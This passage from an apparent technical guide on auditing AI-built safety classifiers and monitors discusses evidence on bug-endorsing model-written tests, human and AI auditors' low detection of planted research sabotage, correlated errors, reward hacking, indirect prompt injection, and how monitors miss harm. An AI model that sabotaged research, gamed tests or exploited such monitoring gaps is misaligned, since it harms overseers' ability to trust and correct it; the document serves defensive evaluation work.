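Both rates are low partly because the experiment left out faults that were easy to find. The important result here is the gap between them. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did little to close it. Supplying the task description alongside the code did not help much either, because the models relied mainly on the code.

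*Coverage*, the usual measure of how thorough tests are, doesn't reveal the problem either. It is the share of a program's lines that run during testing, and it averaged at least 95% for every model in both the fresh and the shared conversations. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also warns that coverage measured on faulty code may not show whether the tests will detect the fault.

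Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found the same pattern in real bugs from open-source Java projects. They gave models either the faulty or the corrected version of a piece of code, then ran the resulting tests on both versions:

| What the model saw | Tests that endorse the bug | Tests that catch the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
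| Corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| A model-written description in place of the faulty code | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| The description together with the faulty code | 3.80% | 3.17% |

When the models were shown faulty code, they wrote more tests that treated the buggy behavior as correct than tests that caught the bug. Using a stronger model may not help, because the models that wrote more bug-catching tests from corrected code also tended to write more tests that accepted the bug from faulty code (a correlation of 0.90). Giving the models a description helped, but only when they weren't also shown the code.

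These experiments used general programming tasks, so the percentages won't carry over to safety tools. The mechanism should, because a model that misreads a policy while writing a filter still has that misreading in its context when it writes the tests. The auditor can check the log to see whether the code or the tests came first, and whether the tests were written in a separate conversation. Better still, someone who hasn't seen the code can use the policy to write down the expected results. Inserting artificial faults to see whether the tests catch them is less useful here, because a test that treats the original error as correct can still catch a new one.

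Tests written by models can miss most faults even when the models have a good specification. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults, but their tests detected at most about 30% of the faults. Existing human-written tests can also miss errors. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared AI-written and human-written versions of 212 changes to open-source projects and found that AI-written code could pass a project's test suite and still be wrong.

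### How many flaws reviewers find

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026) tested how well people can review a full research record. One expert at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did ten research projects as well as possible, then repeated nine of them, three of them twice, with the aim of making the main conclusion wrong. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. The sabotaged records contained 33 planted flaws, including unsuitable experimental designs and poor choices of training method.

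Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits. For each record, they had the code, the results, the final report, a log of file changes and commands, and two AI-written audits. They could use AI assistants and run their own experiments, and they had up to 90 minutes of active work per audit. They knew that about half of the records contained sabotage.

The auditors did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77). Their probability estimates were slightly less accurate, on average, than answering 50% every time. In 155 chances to identify a planted flaw, they succeeded fully in 27 (17%) and partly in 14. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were never identified, even partly.

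The best AI auditors probably did better, although they could not run experiments. GPT-6 Astra had an AUROC of 0.74 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.73. The table shows how well each auditor identified the flaws, with half credit in the last two columns for a partial diagnosis:

| Auditor | Flaws fully identified | Score, one report | Score, two reports pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 17% | 22% | 34% |
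| GPT-6 Astra | 26% | 33% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 32% | 41% |

With only ten projects, none of these models' leads over the human auditors is statistically reliable. Some of the lead may also come from newer technology, because the auditors could not use Astra or Fable 5.1.

Pooling reports raises everyone's scores, and the human score rises to 47% when all three to six human reports on each record are combined. Several short audits also seem to work better than one long one. On the flaws that mattered most to the conclusion, three 30-minute reports by different people scored 39% together, compared with 25% for one 90-minute report. But these figures hold only if someone can pick out the correct diagnoses from the pooled reports. On the sabotaged records, 64 of the fixes people proposed matched a planted flaw and 195 did not, and the auditors were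 only slightly more confident in the ones that matched. A client who pays for several audits should therefore also pay someone to test the proposed fixes.

### What a flag is worth at a low base rate

Half of the records in this experiment contained sabotage, which is far more than anyone expects in practice. Shenoy and colleagues calculate what would happen if only 1% did. Auditors gave a probability of at least 50% to 30 of the 55 sabotaged assignments (55%) and to 17 of the 49 honest ones (35%). Applied to 10,000 projects, these rates give:

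- 100 sabotaged projects, of which auditors flag about 55
- 9,900 honest projects, of which auditors flag about 3,435
- 55 correct flags out of 3,490, or 1.6%

A flag would raise the probability of sabotage from 1% to 1.6%, and the absence of a flag would lower it to about 0.7%. Neither result would help much in deciding about a single project. For half of the flags to be correct, auditors would have to flag only about 0.55% of honest projects instead of 35%. The calculation assumes that auditors would flag projects at the same rates if they expected sabotage to be rare, but they would probably flag fewer.

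### Planted flaws and ordinary errors

A build review looks mostly for ordinary errors, so the 1.6% figure does not apply to it directly. Serious mistakes are surely more common than sabotage. If 30% of builds contained a serious mistake, and auditors flagged builds at the same rates as in the experiment, about 40% of flags would be correct.

The auditors in the experiment also had a harder task than a build reviewer, because they had to tell deliberate sabotage from honest mistakes. A build reviewer doesn't need to know anyone's intentions, since a badly chosen test set spoils the result either way. The honest records could contain real errors too, so some of the "false alarms" may have been mistakes worth fixing. The share of flaws identified is therefore a better guide for a build review than the AUROC.

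Auditors may catch more or less than that share of ordinary errors. The expert knew the honest result in advance and chose flaws that would look reasonable. Nobody hides an ordinary error, so it may leave more traces. Auditors noticed one of the flaws they caught most often because the expert had run an extra comparison late in the project and the results didn't fit. Auditors can ask for such comparisons. But a builder model may repeat the same misunderstanding in the data, the code and the tests, so that nothing in the record contradicts it.

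The experiment shows that a careful review with good tools can miss most of the serious flaws in a project. It doesn't provide a miss rate for build reviews in general, because all 33 flaws came from one person and some closely resembled each other.

### When agents build on their own earlier work

A review becomes harder when the same agents have been writing a company's code for months. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to model a generic AI company whose agents write its internal software, then applies three hazard analysis methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One is used to find ways that ordinary variation can add up to a failure even though no single part has broken.

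*Codebase saturation* is a loop in which an agent writes code, tests and documentation, the company adopts them, and the agent reads them as background for its next task. Reviewers also come to judge new code by what is already there. If the agent has a systematic bias, that bias gradually becomes part of the standard that should expose it. An auditor can look for this by asking what share of the tests agents have written or edited, and whether the company keeps a set of tests that agents can't change.

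A second pattern is that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before its code tends to check whether the code does what the agent claims, instead of asking what it ought to do. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) addresses it with a rule that two people review each safety-relevant change, that the reviewing engineer is not the one who prompted the agent, and that the reviewer sees the agent's explanation only after a first reading. An outside auditor can easily do the same by reading the request and the code before the agent's explanation.

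Safeguards can also weaken together. In the model company, one set of policies governs the agents, the code review and the monitoring, so small exceptions that each seem sensible can loosen all three. Monitoring may also come too late to make up for a weak review, because it happens after an agent's session has ended, and by then the company may already have adopted the code.

The analysis describes how such a company is supposed to work, and Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of these patterns occurs in practice. They had a language model suggest some of the candidate patterns and warn that this may have skewed the selection. The patterns work best as questions to put to a developer.

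### Does automated research hide more errors?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI agents could produce dangerously misleading safety research without intending to sabotage it. They focus mainly on research into whether a future, more capable model is *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Building a safety tool is a smaller task, but much of the argument applies to it.

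The argument starts with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a model's behaviour in real use. Agents that learn such tasks from human feedback also learn the reviewers' mistakes. The argument applies only partly to safety tools, because some of the questions they decide have definite answers, while others call for judgement, as with the disputed labels in HaloGuard's benchmarks.

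Human researchers make such errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why those of AI agents would be harder to find:

- **Optimisation pressure.** Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. The logic is sound, but the evidence is thin. The paper cites Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but its developer caught that behaviour.
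- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent may err in ways that no person would, such as giving a file a name that tells the model under test that it is being tested. Reviewers may not think to look for this. But an odd mistake can also stand out, so this reason could cut either way.
- **Correlation.** Agents with the same weights and training tend to go wrong together. This step has the best support, including the forecasting experiment described earlier, in which even models from different companies made similar errors.
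- **Volume.** Agents produce more work than people can read. That is a real problem if only people do the reviewing. AI auditors can also multiply, though, and more experiments give more chances for a contradiction to appear.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** This may matter for a future superintelligence. It has little bearing on a classifier whose misses people can count.

Correlated errors matter most when someone combines the results of several studies. Suppose ten studies all find a tool safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same grader, and there is a 5% chance that this grader misses an important kind of harm, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%.

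The last step concerns feedback. Most fields rely on later experiments to expose earlier mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't, because releasing a misaligned model could be catastrophic before anyone noticed the error. This step is weaker for most safety tools, because a single failure is less serious. Even so, developers will hear about false alarms sooner than misses, since people may complain when a harmless question is blocked but won't report getting a harmful answer they wanted.

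The argument gives good reasons to expect systematic errors that survive review. It doesn't show that automated research contains more of these errors than human research, because it doesn't compare the two on the same tasks.

Objective benchmarks take a reviewer's judgement out of the scoring, but someone still has to choose the cases, decide the labels and pick which runs to report. The AI scientists that Luo and colleagues studied worked with numerical scores throughout, and they still selected experiments by their test results. AI researchers may also game their scores. If agents write the benchmark as well, its flaws spread to all the work that they optimise against it, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. A benchmark avoids these problems when people outside the build wrote it, the agents never had access to it, and its cases cover the failures that matter.

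### What a build review can establish

A build review can prove that a reported result is unreliable. If the auditor finds in the log that the developer chose the final version by its test score, they can discard that score without knowing how good the tool is. A review can also uncover faults that testers are unlikely to trigger, such as a rule that switches the monitor off during a rare type of system update.

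A review that finds no flaws is much weaker evidence. In 32 of the 55 human audits of sabotaged records, the auditor did not even partly identify any of the major flaws. The build record also describes only the tool, not which harmful requests the supervised system answers, so the conditional miss rate would remain unknown even if the auditor were sure the build had no errors.

That rate must be measured by running both systems on the same cases. Such a test can also expose a flaw whose cause nobody has found. If a monitor returns "safe" whenever its classifier is slow to respond, a tester who slows the classifier down will see harmful actions go through, even if every reviewer overlooked the line of code responsible.

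## Assembling test cases independent of the tool's makers

Developers usually test a classifier on examples they set aside at random from the data they built it with. This *random split* shows whether the tool can handle similar examples. It can't reveal a blind spot in the data, because any kind of example missing from the data is missing from both the training and test sets.

Suppose a builder model writes 10,000 blunt harmful requests, and a script sets aside 2,000 for testing. The tool can score perfectly on those 2,000 and still miss every indirect request. The test can also miss labeling errors. If the builder model labels requests to track an ex-partner's phone as harmless, the tool learns to do the same, and the test counts its answers as correct.

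A random split also favours tools that rely on accidents of the data. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes an entry in a public competition to classify AI models' written reasoning as safe or unsafe. The classifier that did best on data from the same source as its training data had an F1 score of 0.83 on that data. It scored 0.45 on the organisers' test set, where the texts were much shorter and came in more than 15 languages. A simple word-frequency classifier that had looked worse beforehand scored 0.50 on the test set. In a related task, telling AI-written solutions from human ones, one feature found the heading "Final Answer" in 94% of the training examples and in none of the test set.

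### Building the test set

The work has four steps:

1. Collect cases that the builder model did not write. Good sources are incident reports, customer complaints, attacks from rewards programmes, and specialists who have not read the tool's policy.
2. Have people label the cases, or use outcomes that anyone can verify.
3. Add harmless cases that closely resemble the harmful ones, to find out whether the tool blocks too much.
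4. Divide the cases into groups that match the guesses from the lineage table, and add one group that matches no guess.

Public benchmarks are convenient, but the builder model and the supervised system may both have seen them in training, so new, private cases are better evidence. For a monitor over a bank's customer-service agent, the plan might look like this:

| Guess | Harmful cases | Harmless lookalikes | What settles the label |
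|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss indirect wording | Requests from past fraud reports, in the original words | Real customers' questions about similar payments | Two fraud investigators |
| Both miss harms that the written policy omits | Cases from the investigators' own list of harms | Permitted actions on the same accounts | The investigators, before they read the policy |
| Both obey instructions hidden in documents | Emails with a hidden instruction to move money | The same transfer at the customer's own request | Who gave the instruction |
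| None | A random sample of incident reports | A random sample of ordinary traffic | Two investigators |

The last row matters because the guesses may all be wrong.

A test set like this contains far more of the suspicious cases than real traffic does, so the auditor has to weight the results to match real traffic. If the tool misses 40% of indirect requests and 2% of the rest, a test set with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 21%. If only 5% of real harmful requests are indirect, the miss rate for real harmful requests is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%.

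### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

When a developer has trained a tool on several datasets, there is a way to estimate how it will do on data from somewhere new:

1. List the datasets and note who collected each one and how.
2. Set one dataset aside completely.
3. Train the classifier on all the others.
4. Test it on the dataset that was set aside.
5. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn, and report each result separately as well as the overall figure.

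Ordinary *cross-validation* also trains and tests repeatedly, but it divides the individual examples at random, so every dataset ends up on both sides.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared the two methods on classifiers of malicious prompts. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. These included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and *indirect prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email. The harmless prompts included office emails and everyday questions. One dataset had only 114 prompts, and Fomin merged it into a much larger one with the same kind of attack, which left 17 rounds of testing. The main classifiers were linear probes on the activations of four language models:

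| Model that the probe reads | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The overall figures don't show how much results differed between datasets. Six of the datasets had official test sets, and on these the Llama probe's accuracy dropped by between 1 and 25 percentage points when the dataset being tested was left out of its training. On a large collection of password attacks, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. Results also varied by model in ways nobody could have predicted from cross-validation. The Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool outputs, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

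One likely reason for the gap is that many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A classifier that recognises office emails can label them correctly without learning anything about attacks. A second classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time, using Llama's activations. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, and none raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

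The overall AUROC compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, so it falls if one generally gives higher scores than another, even if each separates its own cases well. The results for single datasets don't have this problem, but Fomin's before-and-after figures come from different samples of each dataset.

If the same builder model wrote five of an AI-built tool's datasets, the auditor should set aside all five together, because setting aside only one leaves four with similar patterns in the training data. Fomin's results suggest how much this can matter. The Llama probe caught 71% of plain harmful requests when Fomin set aside the two datasets of such requests one at a time, and 45% when he set aside both together.

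The method requires retraining, so an outside auditor needs the developer's help. It tests the process for making the tool, so the finished tool still needs testing on new cases. A good result also doesn't show that the tool can withstand attackers who adapt to it.

### When a model supplies the labels

A model can label thousands of answers in an hour, but its labels are least reliable on answers produced by attacks, which are the ones an audit most needs labeled correctly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four widely used graders against 6,642 human labels. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open models, using five methods that ranged from simply asking to automated attacks. People rated the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders were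 right only slightly more than half the time.

Their accuracy depended on all three things that the researchers varied:

- **Attack.** On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one grader's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.
- **Model.** When the researchers simply asked the harmful question, another grader was right on 45% of Llama's answers and 58% of those from a Gemma model.
- **Data.** Some requests were much easier to grade than others. Keeping only the 41 easiest raised average accuracy to 70%.

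These figures probably understate how accurate graders are in general. People labelled only answers that a fifth, separate grader had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any grader gets right. By the paper's counts, 5,205 of the flagged answers were harmless, though its percentages swap the harmless and harmful classes. Because people labelled only flagged answers, the experiment also can't show how often the fifth grader missed a harmful one, and those errors matter most when estimating a miss rate.

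Adding more graders did not solve the problem. On some requests, nearly all the graders agreed on a wrong answer. One grader was right on 59% of answers overall, but on only 30% of those where the other three were all wrong. If the graders' errors were independent, the two figures would be about the same.

A model grader can still save work if people check samples of both the answers it flags and the answers it doesn't. Suppose it flags 200 of 2,000 answers as harmful. People read 100 of the flagged answers and find 60 harmful, then read 300 of the other 1,800 and find 3 harmful. The estimate is 200 × 60% + 1,800 × 1% = 138 harmful answers, instead of the grader's 200. The estimate of 18 harmful answers among the unflagged ones is the less certain part, since the true number could be anywhere from about 4 to 52.

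### What human labels cost

People disagree as well, although less than these graders did. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers labelled 2,370 answers and paid workers from a labelling company to label the other 4,272. The workers first had to pass a ten-example quiz. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether an answer was harmful. With a sample this small, the true figure could be between about 88% and 98%.

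Reviewers agree less as the categories get finer. Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NodeSyn*, had three people review each entry in a list of sensitive topics. The reviewers agreed at least 90% of the time on the two broader levels of the list, but disagreed so much on the most detailed level that the team trained a model to write that level.

The price of labelling depends mostly on who does it. Suppose a label takes three minutes, two people label each of 1,000 cases, and a third settles the 10% on which they differ. That makes 2,100 labels, or 105 hours of work, which costs $5,250 at $50 an hour or $21,000 if specialists do it at $200 an hour. The work can also distress labellers, who may have to read about suicide or abuse for hours. Rashid and colleagues give this as one reason to have models write such cases.

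Label errors also limit how low a miss rate an audit can measure. If 50 of 1,000 cases labelled harmful are actually harmless, a perfect tool will let those 50 through and appear to miss 5%. A second reader should therefore recheck every apparent miss and a random sample of the apparent catches, without knowing which are which. Rechecking only the apparent errors, as HaloGuard's makers did, can remove label mistakes that make the tool look worse while keeping those that make it look better.

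Verifiable outcomes, such as a log entry showing that an agent sent a payment, avoid much of this work, but the outcome has to match what the audit is testing. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while hidden instructions try to divert them. AgentDojo records whether an attack succeeded by the end of a task, but not which step was the violation. Ray did not label every step with the final result, because many earlier steps were harmless.

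An auditor also should not assume that a case designed to cause a violation did cause one. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), people read the agents' logs and found violations in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases, depending on the model. Counting all 60 as violations would have added as many as six false misses to a monitor's record.

### Human-written and synthetic cases

Synthetic test cases are much cheaper than human-written ones, but how a model generates them matters a lot. Rashid and colleagues at Google compared three kinds of test questions about medical advice and self-harm. Some came from existing human-written datasets. Others were *generic synthetic*, meaning that the researchers simply asked a model for creative questions on the topic.

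The third kind came from their own method, NodeSyn. A language model first breaks a topic into categories and subcategories, which experts review. A second model, trained on 2,576 expert-written examples, adds a more detailed third level. Another model then searches for published sources on each entry and extracts details such as the country and the group affected. Finally, a model writes questions from the category, these details and a type of user.

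The team put the questions to four mainstream models. For medical advice, an answer failed if it gave no warning or disclosure. For self-harm, it failed if it was harmful or risky. The table shows the average failure rates across the four models:

| Test questions | Medical advice | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Generic synthetic | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| NodeSyn, two levels of detail | 24.9% | 13.8% |
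| NodeSyn, three levels of detail | 29.8% | 16.5% |

An auditor using only the generic questions would have concluded that these models rarely fail on medical advice. The structured questions found at least as many failures as the human-written ones, and the additional level of detail helped. The paper's headline claim of failure rates "up to five times higher" than those on human-written questions holds for one model on self-harm. On medical advice, another model failed on 32.3% of the NodeSyn questions and 31.8% of the human-written ones.

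A single language model graded all the answers, and reviewers found 60 errors in a sample of 700. That error rate, nearly 9%, is higher than several of the failure rates in the comparison, so the small differences mean little. The human-written self-harm questions were also a weak baseline, because they came from a dataset for detecting suicidal thoughts in forum posts and nobody wrote them to make a model fail.

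Rashid and colleagues also ran the self-harm questions through three guard models. One rated 56% of the NodeSyn questions safe, compared with 14% of the human-written ones. Some of the questions came from imagined researchers and healthcare workers, and a guard may be right to allow those, so the 56% isn't a miss rate.

A model's tests can expose its own blind spots if something outside the model decides what to write about and whether the result is harmful. For instance, a model may write a good example of a fraud it wouldn't recognise if a person gives it the police report and labels the example. Karne's experiment worked this way, since the language model only reworded requests that were already harmful, and the indirect wording exposed failures in both Gemma and its monitors. A model working from its own ideas of harm has no such help. NodeSyn falls between these two cases, because experts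 and published sources shape the questions, but models still choose the sources and grade the answers.

The NodeSyn results show how often other models failed, but not whether the questions covered the generator's own weaknesses. An auditor can test this by having people and the generator each write 300 harmful cases for the same categories. People label all 600, and the generator then acts as the guard. If it misses 5% of its own cases and 20% of the human ones, its test cases may be leaving out the kinds of harm it fails to recognize. The human cases could also just be harder, so an unrelated guard should judge both sets for comparison.

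### Harmless lookalikes

A false alarm rate depends on which harmless cases are in the test. At its default threshold, Fomin's Llama probe flagged 0.4% of a set of everyday instructions but 17% of a set of office emails. The average over all the harmless prompts was about 7%, and a company that relied on it when planning to screen email would badly underestimate its false alarms.

The choice of harmless cases can also reverse the ranking of two tools. Fomin used four prompts to ask Llama 3.1 8B to detect indirect injections. With a few worked examples, it caught 46% of the injections and flagged 3.5% of harmless text. When the prompt told it to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% but flagged 91% of harmless emails from the same benchmark as some of the attacks, so it looks far better only if those false alarms are left out.

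The most useful harmless lookalike differs from the harmful case only in what makes that case harmful. HaloGuard's training data has pairs of this kind, but a model wrote both halves. For an independent test, a person should write the pairs, or the auditor should build them so that the label follows from the construction. Ray used the second method with 123 actions from AgentDojo. Each action appeared twice with identical text, once as a request from the user and once as an instruction in untrusted material. Only the user had the authority to give instructions, so nobody had to judge which version was a violation. One small model rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 15 pairs and rated both versions the same in the other 108. A larger model ranked 116 of the 123 pairs correctly.

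An audit also has to measure how much work over-blocking prevents. In one of Ray's experiments, a monitor blocked 85% of an agent's actions on a set of office tasks. It cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 26% to 16%, although no attack succeeded on those tasks even without the monitor.

### One guard, several kinds of violation

A single detection rate can hide poor performance on one kind of case. Ray ran Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, on two sets of agent tasks. It flagged 85% of the violations in a hand-made set but only 54% of the malicious instructions from AgentDojo. The false alarm rates were similar, at 9% and 10%.

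The hand-made set had only 60 actions, and AgentDojo supplied only 35 malicious instructions, so the true rate behind the 54% could be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. The 31-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, which gave the guard each AgentDojo instruction without its context. An instruction to send a payment looks harmless if nothing shows that it came from an attacker.

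Fomin's much larger test found the same pattern. It also included Prompt Guard 2, a Meta classifier for detecting attacks on models:

| Kind of prompt | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4% | 36.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 48.5% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 27.4% | 37.3% |
| Attempts to extract a secret | 15.2% | 100.0% |
| Harmless prompts | 3.0% | 0.4% |

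Neither guard is simply better. If a test set were 90% plain harmful requests and 10% indirect injections, Llama Guard 3 would catch 90% of all cases but miss almost three-quarters of the injections. An audit should therefore report a separate catch rate for each group and include enough cases in each to make that rate reliable.

### How many cases each group needs

If a tool's true miss rate is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance that it misses none of *n* harmful cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

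(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so when there are no misses in *n* cases, the upper bound *p* on the miss rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. Finding no misses in 60 cases is therefore consistent with a true miss rate of 5%.

The numerator grows if the tool does miss some cases:

| Misses found | Upper bound on the miss rate | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
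|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1,050 |

Planning for the top row is risky. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss. The auditor should also fix the number of cases in advance, because a developer who keeps adding cases will eventually get a result that looks good and can stop there.

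Ray had too few cases to set useful thresholds. He set each monitor's threshold from about 17 known violations, using a method that guarantees an average miss rate below a chosen target. For a target of 5%, the method needs at least 19 violations. With fewer, it can guarantee the target only by blocking everything, as happened with all 23 monitors he tested.

Variations of one request aren't independent cases. A common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of variations per request and *r* is the correlation between their results. Suppose 300 cases consist of 30 requests in ten versions each, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 5.5, so the 300 cases are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound on the miss rate after no misses is 5.5% instead of 1%. Adding 30 new requests would help much more than adding ten more versions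 of each existing request.

Testing many groups also raises the chance that at least one bound is wrong. With ten independent groups and a 5% risk for each, that chance can reach 40%. To keep the overall risk at about 5%, each group needs a 99.5% bound, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 5.3. Showing a miss rate below 1% in every group would then require 530 cases per group with no misses.

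These numbers apply to the tool's own miss rate. Estimating the conditional miss rate takes many more cases. If the supervised system fails on 5% of the cases in a group, the auditor needs about 6,000 cases to collect 300 failures. It therefore helps to run a small pilot on the supervised system first and spend most of the labelling budget on the groups where the system fails.

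## Measuring whether the tool and the supervised system fail together

The auditor runs the supervised system and the safety tool on the same labelled test cases and records whether the system, the tool or both fail on each case. The tool has to judge every request, including those the system refuses. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the tool does worse on the requests the system answers.

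### One table and three measures

Suppose that 1,000 harmful requests give these results:

| | Tool misses | Tool catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System answers | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| System refuses | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The joint miss rate is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. The tool misses 40 of the 100 requests that the system answers, a conditional miss rate of 40%, but only 4.4% of the requests that the system refuses. If the failures were independent, the tool would miss 8% of the 100 answered requests, which makes 8 joint misses instead of 40.

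*Error consistency* puts the overlap on a scale that allows comparisons between pairs of systems. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced it to compare image classifiers with people. It starts from the observed agreement, c_obs, which is the share of cases where both systems are right or both are wrong. It then subtracts c_exp, the agreement expected from two independent systems with the same accuracies:

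c_obs = (40 + 860) ÷ 1,000 = 0.900

c_exp = 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.836

k = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp) = 0.064 ÷ 0.164 = 0.39

A k of 0 means independence, and a k of 1 means the two systems fail on exactly the same cases. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains the values in between using a tool that copies the system's result, right or wrong, on some share of the requests and decides independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, k equals the share copied. If their accuracies differ, k needs a small correction to give the share. In the example the share is 36%, which is also the gap between the tool's two miss rates, 40% and 4.4%.

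Unequal accuracies limit how high k can go. In the example, at most 80 failures can coincide, so k can't exceed 0.88. In Karne's experiment, the limit for Llama Guard 3 on directly worded requests was lower, about 0.58, because the guard missed many more requests than Gemma answered. The figures give a k of only about 0.32, although the guard's conditional miss rate was 65%. An auditor should therefore base decisions on the joint and conditional miss rates and use k mainly to compare pairs of systems with similar accuracies.

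### How certain the numbers are

In the example, the 95% interval is about 2.9% to 5.4% for the joint miss rate and 31% to 50% for the conditional miss rate. For k, Klein and colleagues recommend the *bootstrap*:

1. Draw 1,000 requests at random from the 1,000 in the test, allowing repeats, and keep each request's two results together.
2. Compute k for this sample.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

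The interval here is about 0.29 to 0.49. With the same proportions but only 200 requests, it would be about 0.17 to 0.61. If the test contains several variations of each request, the auditor should draw all the variations of a request together.

When Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to two well-known benchmarks that compare image models with people, many of the reported differences between models were small enough to be sampling noise. So an auditor with a few hundred cases shouldn't call one tool more independent than another because its k is 0.35 instead of 0.42. The measure is also unreliable when failures are rare. If either system makes no errors in the test, k is 0 however many the other makes, and small samples from very accurate systems tend to understate k.

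Multiplying two systems' miss rates assumes that they fail independently, which is hard to confirm when failures are rare. If each system misses one harmful request in 1,000 and they fail independently, both will miss the same request about once in a million. Confirming that rate would take about three million harmful requests without a joint miss. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli likewise argue that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical software needs. They also find the informal arguments for independence too weak.

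### False alarms on harmless requests

Overlap has the opposite effect on harmless requests. Suppose that of 1,000 harmless requests, the system wrongly refuses 50, the tool flags 30, and 15 of these are the same requests. That gives a k of 0.35. A user gets no answer if the system refuses the request or the tool flags it, so 65 requests go unanswered, compared with about 78 if the errors were independent. The tool's false alarm rate is 3%, but it adds only 15 refusals per 1,000 requests because the system already refuses the other 15 it flags.

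The auditor should calculate k separately for harmful and harmless requests. For example, two systems might each let through 30% of 1,000 harmful requests, independently of each other, and block none of 1,000 harmless ones. On the harmful requests, k is 0. On all 2,000 requests, it is 0.18, only because both systems make all their errors on harmful requests.

### When there is more than one way to be wrong

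Error consistency counts two wrong verdicts as agreement even if they differ. It also ignores how confident each system was. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, address both limitations with a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It keeps the formula for k but changes the two quantities in it:

observed agreement = average over all cases of the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over the options o

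chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two systems give to option o, and a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. If a system reports only its verdict, the option it chose gets a probability of 1.

Suppose a system and a tool sort 100 requests into four categories: permit, permit with a warning, refer to staff, and refuse. Each is wrong on 20 requests, including 10 that both get wrong. Error consistency is 0.38 regardless of which wrong categories they choose. CAPA is 0.42 if they choose the same wrong category on all 10 shared errors, 0.28 if they do so on five, and 0.13 if they never do.

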